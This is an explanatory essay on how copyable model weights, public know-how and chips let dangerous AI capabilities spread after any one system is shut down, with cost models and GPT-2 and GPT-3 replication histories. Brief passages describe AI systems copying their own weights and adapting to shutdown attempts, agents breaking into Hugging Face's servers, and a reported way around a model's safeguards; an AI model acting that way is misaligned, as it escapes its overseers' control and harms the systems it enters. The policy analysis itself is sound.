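# How the Reproducibility of AI Know-How and Hardware Makes Catastrophic Risk Persist

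## What is copied when an AI capability spreads

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or explaining a laboratory procedure. It depends on a trained model, the know-how to make and use such models, and the specialised chips that do the calculating. People other than the original developer can obtain all three by download, purchase, imitation or theft. This is the basis for the claim examined here, that shutting down or locking away one system removes little of the risk if others can obtain the ingredients of a dangerous capability.

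How much a shutdown reduces the danger depends on what other groups have. If they hold copies of the model, a shutdown removes only one operator. If no copy survives but they have the chips and the methods, it delays the danger for as long as they need to train another model. It removes most of the danger only if one developer is far ahead of everyone else, and then only until somebody catches up.

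In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this method had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It had a commercial reason to say so, and finding a handful of simple flaws is a small part of what its models can do. But if it was right about those flaws, the other models were adequate substitutes for finding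 them, and people could still do so after the order took Anthropic's models away.

### Weights

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

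The files are small enough to copy with ordinary office equipment. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the biggest models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. The weights account for most of that, since 2.8 trillion of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each come to 1.4 terabytes. A one-gigabit office line moves the whole file in about three and a half hours, and the copy fits on a portable hard drive and can do everything the original can.

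The developer decides who may make that copy, at least at the start. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and others send requests to its service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. "Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data, which most "open" releases leave out.

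A developer that runs a closed model can watch how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned the accounts. Nobody can do this when a stranger runs a model on their own machines, and the stranger can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can also shut off a closed model the same day, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic still had the weights, though, and anyone who stole them would have had the models too. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

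A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take down a model's page, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it and post it elsewhere. On the day that Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so it would have remained on sale even if Moonshot had closed its own service that evening. The model's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but this matters more to companies with legal departments than to other users. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

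Tracing copies is not much easier. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for hiding an identifying pattern in a model's weights, or for testing whether one model descends from another. Making these patterns survive later modification is an unsolved problem. They also help only an investigator who already has the suspect model, so they can't reveal copies stored elsewhere. No one can currently prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

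### Know-how

Know-how covers the methods, data recipes, code and practical experience needed to train a model and run it well. Much of it spreads publicly. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, notes that Moonshot and Alibaba presented models of more than two trillion parameters within days of each other in July 2026. It says this suggests that training at such a scale now has a reusable recipe, which Moonshot's technical report sets out. Older parts of the recipe had been public for years. A method published in 2019 split a model's largest matrices across many chips, and by 2021 Nvidia had combined several kinds of splitting to run training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips.

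Once a method is public, outsiders can improve it. Moonshot released the code for one of Kimi K3's main components. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, built the code into its own program. An independent programmer then rewrote it to run faster on an older Nvidia chip, and within a day of that the team had tested his improvements on newer hardware and adopted them. None of them needed Moonshot's permission, and anyone who later uses vLLM benefits from their work, even without knowing there was a problem to solve.

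Some know-how does not spread this way. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips its main training run used, how much text went into it or how long it took. Wallstreetcn argues that the real hurdle is efficiency, since many groups could start such a run but far fewer could keep thousands of chips busy and produce a good model. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice, find hard to write down and take with them when they change jobs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, observes that relatively few researchers can yet advance the frontier (the most capable models at a given date). A government might therefore notice if a rival gathered them into a secret project. These people can be traced in a way that papers cannot, but neither can be usefully recalled. Barnett rates continued algorithmic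 progress, meaning better methods that cut the computation needed for a given ability, as almost impossible to reverse.

A developer can also acquire abilities without the weights or the full recipe through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The developer still needs a decent model to start from, and distillation alone cannot advance the frontier because it requires a stronger model that already exists. But the teacher can be a closed model, so a company that keeps its weights perfectly secure still exposes some of the model's abilities to copying whenever it sells the model's answers.

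### Chips

Each additional AI chip has to be manufactured. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that similarly few suppliers make the memory and the lithography machines those factories need. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Chips can therefore be counted as they leave the factory, unlike files and ideas. An inspector can also, in principle, take a chip out of use by unplugging it, whereas deleting a file leaves any other copies intact.

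Chips are harder to track once their makers have sold them. Smuggled chips leave no formal record, and Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips already in circulation. People can also use chips without owning them, since cloud companies rent them by the hour. So how useful chips are as a point of control depends on how many a person needs, and making a model takes far more chips than using one.

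### Training against inference

Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip) to train but then run on a cluster of only a few.

The gap comes from the amount of calculation and the amount of memory that training requires. During training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and corrects its weights along the way. The total amount of calculation is called the training compute, and finishing it within weeks or months takes a great many chips working at once. For memory, Wallstreetcn calculates that Kimi K3's weights take up 5.56 terabytes in the 16-bit format common in training, and that the corrections, the running records behind them and the intermediate results bring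 the total to tens of terabytes. It estimates that somewhat more than a thousand chips could in theory train the model. Adding more chips would mainly make training faster.

Moonshot's real chip total is uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who say Alibaba leases Moonshot a cluster of around 20,000 Nvidia chips to train and run the Kimi models. Alibaba disputes the type of chip but has not denied the number.

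The figures for inference are much firmer because outsiders have run the model themselves. The vLLM team recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and gives sixteen as the minimum for the slightly older B200. The day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that is not on the official list. The service answered its first requests about eleven minutes after start-up, and the rent came to $64 an hour. This was a single run by a company that rents out chips, but the price is easy to check and its order of magnitude matters most. At that rate, running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $560,000, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

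This is why a finished model is much harder to contain than an unfinished one. Before training ends, a government that wants to stop it has to find one very large cluster running for weeks or months. If it succeeds, the model is never finished, though the government must still deal with the partial versions that developers save along the way. After training ends, the government has to worry about every group of machines big enough to run the model. If the reported 20,000 chips were H100s, they could run 625 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each, and each group of 32 could sit in a separate building. Barnett concludes that restricting inference is substantially harder than restricting training, and that a government would do far better to prevent a dangerous model than to try to contain it afterward.

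A few chips still limit what their owner can do, however. On sixteen of Nvidia's current top chips, the vLLM team measured 118 tokens (word fragments) a second for a single user, or 370 with a small helper model that guesses ahead. That is enough for one person who is willing to wait. Running thousands of copies in parallel takes a data centre, and tasks that require very long chains of reasoning may need one too. Barnett accepts that dangerous uses requiring this much computing power might stay confined to large clusters that governments could monitor. He also warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects how developers build models today and could blur.

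### Which harms need the best model

How much a shutdown achieves also depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The most discussed near-term harms are large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and careless deployment of systems that act beyond their instructions. Some policies have a fixed-capability target, which is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Others have a frontier target, which moves with the abilities of the best models. The difference matters because open-weight models take time to match the performance of closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put this capability lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute has also studied it.

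Biological weapons are the clearest case where the level of AI capability needed to cause a catastrophe stays fixed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The release of a more capable model does not make the human body more resistant to an old pathogen. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) makes the same point about models released today and still in circulation in 2035. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can raise the level somewhat by screening orders, and governments can do so by stockpiling vaccines. It does not rise by itself, however, so an attacker who cannot use this year's best model can wait for a free one that is good enough.

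How capable a model a cyberattacker needs depends on the target. Last year's model is probably a poor weapon against a bank or cloud company whose defenders use the newest models to find and fix their own flaws, so the attacker needs one near the frontier. More than 70 companies used similar reasoning in a July 2026 letter defending open weights, quoted by CBS News, which argued that defenders need models comparable to those of the attackers. But when a water utility runs equipment that nobody has updated in ten years, the skill needed to attack it stays the same, and each new open-weight release enables more people to reach that level.

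Harm from careless deployment requires a system that can carry out long tasks by itself, access to something that matters, and an operator who is not watching closely. It does not require malice or a top-ranked model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, so the frontier companies are evidently capable of this carelessness themselves. A stronger model can get past more barriers and so do more damage, but a modestly capable one is enough, and open weights multiply the number of operators, some of whom will be careless. Removing the single best model leaves most of this risk in place, as it does for biological weapons and attacks on neglected equipment. It does reduce the risk of attacks on well-defended targets until other models catch up.

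### People copying models, and models copying themselves

A model that copies itself is a different threat from the cases above, in which a person decides to make the copy. Barnett describes systems that could acquire computing power, move their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system would still face the physical limits already described. A model the size of Kimi K3 would have to transfer 1.56 terabytes unnoticed and find at least eight top-end chips at the destination.

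Self-copying would change whom a government can act on. When people spread a model, every new copy has an owner who wanted it, and prices, licences, export rules and criminal law can all influence that owner. A self-copying system may have no such owner, and the proposed remedies become desperate. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He adds that a system might be able to copy itself and still be incapable of large-scale harm. The claim that risk persists doesn't depend on self-copying either, since people also spread models for their own reasons, as when Kimi K3 reached seven hosting companies on its first day because they wanted to sell it.

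## Theory: why a given capability gets cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

Someone who can neither download nor steal a dangerous model may still be able to train an equivalent, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

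Pilz and colleagues argue that this generally doesn't close the gap between rich and poor developers, because whatever makes an old model cheap also lets the richest developers train a better new one.

### One improvement, two effects

In this model, a developer who invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b = h(i) operations, where the function h describes the price performance of the hardware. Training with that budget produces an AI model with performance p = a(b), where a describes the efficiency of the algorithms. An investment of i dollars therefore yields performance p = a(h(i)). "Performance" here means a measured score, such as how well an AI model predicts the next word. A capability, such as writing working code, may appear quite suddenly as the score improves.

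Both functions improve over time. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for the 93% ImageNet score every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, each improvement in chips or algorithms shifts the curve up and to the left. A given level of performance then requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, measured horizontally for access and vertically for performance. For example, a training method that lets a university match last year's best model also lets the biggest spender beat it.

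The paper illustrates this with a large company that develops the most advanced models, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large company is the first to do so, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company has developed new capabilities that nobody else has. For simplicity, the paper assumes that budgets stay constant, new methods reach everyone equally, and nobody uses anyone else's model.

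The biggest spenders should usually be the first to build a model with a given dangerous capability, but they may not be the first to notice it. Without thorough testing, a developer may find out what people can do with a model only after releasing it. Biology may also be an exception to the usual order. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. A small laboratory could conceivably build a dangerous specialised model of that size before any large company did.

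The model also shows that a leader's restraint achieves little by itself. Suppose a company finds that its newest system is uncontrollable and never deploys it. The cost of training an equivalent keeps falling, and Pilz and colleagues warn that this greatly increases the risk that someone eventually builds one. The company has gained time, but how much depends on how fast the cost falls.

### How long a follower waits

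Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but a rough estimate needs only one more assumption, which is that the cost of a given capability falls by a constant factor f each year. If the capability first costs C dollars, then after t years it costs C/f^t. An actor with B dollars can afford it once C/f^t equals B, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

Suppose the capability first costs $100 million and the actor has $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the actor can afford it after ln(100)/ln(f) years. That is 4.2 years if f is 3, 2.0 years if f is 10 and 1.1 years if f is 60. The table also gives the wait for a richer and a poorer actor.

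| Actor's budget | Wait at f = 3 | Wait at f = 10 | Wait at f = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the budget, it grows slowly as the budget shrinks. An actor with $10,000 has a hundredth of the money of one with $1 million but waits only twice as long. The leader also advances during the wait. At f = 3, by the time the $1 million actor reaches the given capability, the leader's unchanged $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

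The right value of f is uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes yearly gains of 1.4 times from hardware and 2.8 times from algorithms. Multiplying these gives an f of about 3.9, which makes the wait in the example 3.4 years.

Budgets change too. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. If the next dangerous capability first costs $1 billion and the follower still has $1 million, the wait at f = 3 grows from 4.2 years to 6.3. A follower can therefore fall further behind in years while every existing capability keeps getting cheaper. If the follower's budget doubles every year, the wait for the $100 million capability drops to 2.6 years.

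A follower needs more than money to train a model, although the formula treats training as a purchase. Besides the skill to run a large cluster, it needs suitable data, which in specialised fields may be scarce or belong to one company. It also needs chips at close to the market price, which a state under export controls may not get, and it needs the new methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that advances now reach outsiders mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. These obstacles make the effective f smaller for a follower than for the leader.

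The formula is best read as the time a competent actor must wait if it has to train a model from scratch. Many actors will have an easier route. Theft or the release of a model's weights shortens the wait, possibly to nothing, and distillation shortens it somewhat.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

The access effect causes problems for policies that target a fixed capability, but hardly any for policies that target the frontier. The AI policy researcher Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this difference. The best models at any given time still require the largest clusters, so a government that tracks the frontier has only a few developers to watch. If it instead tries to keep a fixed capability out of reach, it has to watch more people every year because the cost of that capability keeps falling.

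Toner is answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that nobody can currently be relied on to stop them. But she rejects the idea of preventing access indefinitely.

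Toner explains why nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent for such a policy, are a misleading one. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the enrichment it required, fell every year, governments could at first monitor large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. AI has developed in this way, unlike nuclear technology. Toner observes that often only a couple of years pass between needing a world-class cluster to do something and doing it on a high-end gaming chip.

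That last comparison probably overstates the speed of progress a little. The cluster trains the first model, whereas the gaming chip only runs a later one, so part of the drop comes from the usual difference in computing power between training and inference. This makes no difference to someone planning an attack, who can use a model that somebody else has trained.

Whether a policy makes sense depends on its target. Toner thinks export controls on chips can't stop a person from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

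Toner accepts that defenders with the newest models can sometimes hold off attackers with older ones. Pilz and colleagues are also hopeful about cybersecurity, where a rich defender can run a better model and many more copies of it. But they point out that even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A lead in AI is of limited use if the defence also requires a drug that takes a factory and several months to produce. Toner would rather use the interval before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, for preparations of every kind.

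She limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape control. But the argument about falling costs seems to apply to those systems too. If some fixed level of ability is enough to make a system uncontrollable, then reaching that level gets cheaper over time, as in the example of the company that shelves its model.

### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

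Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leaders can lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and other developers catch up. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT think returns to scale diminish so steeply that cheap, "meek" models will approach the best ones in general, not only on tasks with a ceiling.

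Their argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula linking compute to performance:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is the training compute. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is so small, halving the part of the loss above 1.7 takes nearly ninety times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer who spends $1,000 on a training run every year with a leader who starts from the same $1,000 and multiplies the sum by 3.57 annually. Better chips and algorithms help both. The meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9 times a year and the leader's about 14 times, so after t years the gap in loss is

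1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the compute they both started with. Each term shrinks towards zero, and the difference between them must do so too, though it grows first. On these numbers the gap peaks after a little over three years, at about 24% of the removable loss that both developers began with. It is down to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and an older scaling law puts the peak at about ten years.

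The argument is weakest where it infers ability from loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss may correspond to a large difference in skill, especially when two systems compete. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, since such models do more than imitate human text. Their data were mixed. The best models that were cheap to run were quickly catching up with the best models overall, but when they compared models by size, the gap looked constant or even seemed to be widening.

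A follow-up from the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), narrows the claim considerably. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Common unlimited measures grow faster than this extremely slow rate.

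Whether the gap between cheap models and the best ones seems to be shrinking or growing can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a task has many steps and any mistake ruins the whole task. A cheap model gets 99% of steps right and the best model gets 99.9%. These rates look nearly equal, but the cheap model has an even chance of completing only 69 steps in a row, compared with 693 for the best model. As both improve, the difference in success per step shrinks to almost nothing, while the difference in the length of task they can complete keeps growing.

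Chess shows why both measures can be right. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger chess program doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it still helps in a match against another computer.

Some dangerous capabilities resemble the match against a human. Fogelson and colleagues mention reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Once a model can do these things, further improvement may add little to the harm. Other quantities have no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, or depend on the opponent, such as how well the attacker adapts to active defenders. The leaders could keep a large advantage in both of these cases.

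Whether the Meek Models prediction comes true matters little for the persistence of risk, because a follower can fall further behind the leader every year and still reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. In a stylised calculation by Fogelson and colleagues, a developer on a constant budget moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. It reaches the leader's year-five capabilities in year nine and the leader's year-ten capabilities in year eighteen.

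### Advances that pay off only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a better algorithm helps every developer in the same proportion, as assumed so far. The paper calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large training runs a great deal but does little for small ones, or even harms them. It compares advances by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

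Their main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 on which modern language models rest. They estimate from its published results that it gave a 20- to 50-fold gain, although an older design called the LSTM can be more efficient in small models. They also trained small language models, in which three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent improvements made the smaller of these models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain to date.

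Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a similar result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when they tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much worse it performed. Those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

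When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute, and that at small scales it has been far slower than people assumed. However, the extrapolation is a long one, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of any current frontier model.

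If they are right, f is not constant. As the price of a capability falls towards what a small actor can pay, the training run also gets smaller and the best methods save less. The waits in the table are then too short, especially for the poorest actor. The correction may be modest for an actor with $1 million. At the Meek Models paper's figure of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, $1 million buys 10²³ operations, thousands of times more than the original transformer needed. According to Sanderson and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each word, show their largest benefits above about that scale.

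Scale may matter more for discovering a method than for using it. Josephson argues that laboratories with large clusters will find most of the big advances, because these look unpromising in small tests. Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford a frontier training run. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips.

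He seems right about that, but a follower does not have to repeat the search. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, though some people doubt that number. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent, so limited access to chips did not prevent it from using them. Hardware controls may well slow the arrival of new methods, but they do much less to stop others from using methods they already know.

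### Gains made after training

The arguments above all rest on the assumption that training determines a model's ability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, that this is becoming a poor approximation. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in what people can do with a model that do not come from a better base model.

One source is inference, since a model often does better when it spends more computation on a question, by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. Goemans and colleagues cite one such method that raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to the level of OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. But the user pays for the extra computation on every question, and the returns diminish.

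Another source is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and checks the results. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Building a good scaffold takes expertise, but anyone can copy it once its design is known.

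Restricted assets, by contrast, widen the gap between a state and an amateur, because the gains stay with whoever holds the asset. A government could combine a model with classified data on pathogens or secret knowledge of software flaws, and get abilities that the developer had no way to test for. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

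Critics usually object that the base model still limits what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They also expect complex scaffolds to yield more as base models improve, which helps the leaders as much as anyone. But they argue that as widely available abilities improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems remain at the frontier. They want to supplement rules for models with rules for the systems, companies and cloud services around them. Google DeepMind has an interest in spreading responsibility beyond model developers, but that does not affect the technical argument.

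It also exposes a gap in the waiting-time formula, which assumes that a follower reaches a dangerous capability by training a new model. A model already in circulation may gain that capability without more training. Tests before release measure what testers could get the model to do with the tools and computing budget they had. Toner worries that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Everyone with a copy and enough chips to use it would then no longer have to wait for the capability.

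## Case histories: models and methods reproduced, leaked or stolen

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but did not release the full version. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

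Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model was released on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats GPT-2 as the standard example of a developer using time as a policy tool. Outsiders were copying the model throughout this period, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

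One of the copies came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with transformers or with Google's TPU chips. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. A Google research programme lent him the chips for the main training run, which took around a week. Much of his trouble came from missing or incorrect documentation. He lost hours to a function for linking several chips, which Google's manual described but its programmers had never finished. His post lists several differences from OpenAI's model and gives no test scores, so although his model was the same size, it may not have been as good.

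Leahy planned to publish his weights in July but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the staged release. Two master's students at Brown University, who also had no experience with language models, did publish theirs. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from other researchers, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000. The students' model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. It came out in August, roughly six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its full version.

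Computing power was the bottleneck in both cases, and Google removed it by providing chips for free. The training text was on the public web, and OpenAI had published the general method. Restraint among researchers had some effect, since Leahy held back and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models. But it could last only until one capable group disagreed. The Brown team thought publishing would help people detect machine-written text, so it made its model available to everybody.

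It's hard to say what the delay achieved. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Solaiman and colleagues add that states and sophisticated criminals are especially hard to monitor. GPT-2 is good evidence of how quickly a withheld model reappears, but there was too little visible harm for the case to show much about whether delay prevents it.

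Almost anyone can now afford to train a model that performs as well as GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000 and said he had now beaten GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests in three hours, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, somewhat slower than the factor of 3.9 that the Meek Models paper assumes. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the previous section gave reasons to expect slower gains at small scale.

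### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. This time OpenAI published no weights, not even those of smaller versions. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how the technology then spread through nine similar models.

Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months. It published no paper on Gopher until December 2021, a year after finishing it, so for that year the public record made OpenAI's lead look much longer than it was. The first successful explicit replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Meta released it in May 2022 to researchers who applied for access. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), the Meta team, called it comparable to GPT-3. They also published their code and a logbook of the infrastructure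 problems they had met, which recorded some of what engineers usually learn only on the job.

It is debatable whether OPT-175B replicated GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, which only just met the study's threshold for "equally good", and Cottier later wrote in a forum comment that he would probably no longer count it as a success. If it doesn't count, the wait for a replication was longer than 23 months. This mattered less to anyone who only wanted an adequate substitute, who by the summer of 2022 could also download BLOOM, a free model of similar size from an international project.

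The study estimates what each model cost, with wide 90% ranges for the computing:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain a large part of the fall in cost. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Free software for training very large models was also available by then. But even the cheaper project was far too expensive for most people. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in those two years had come from an AI company with more than $10 million, alone or in partnership with universities or states. EleutherAI,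 a volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, produced a model with only 20 billion parameters.

He concluded that computing power was the main obstacle and skilled staff the second. He estimated that computing for a typical project cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the data. Skill and money could partly replace each other. He thought a team of about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could succeed with $10 million for computing, because the budget would cover mistakes. With $2 million, the team would need the kind of talent and hardware found at the world's top three to seven laboratories.

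#### What publication gave away

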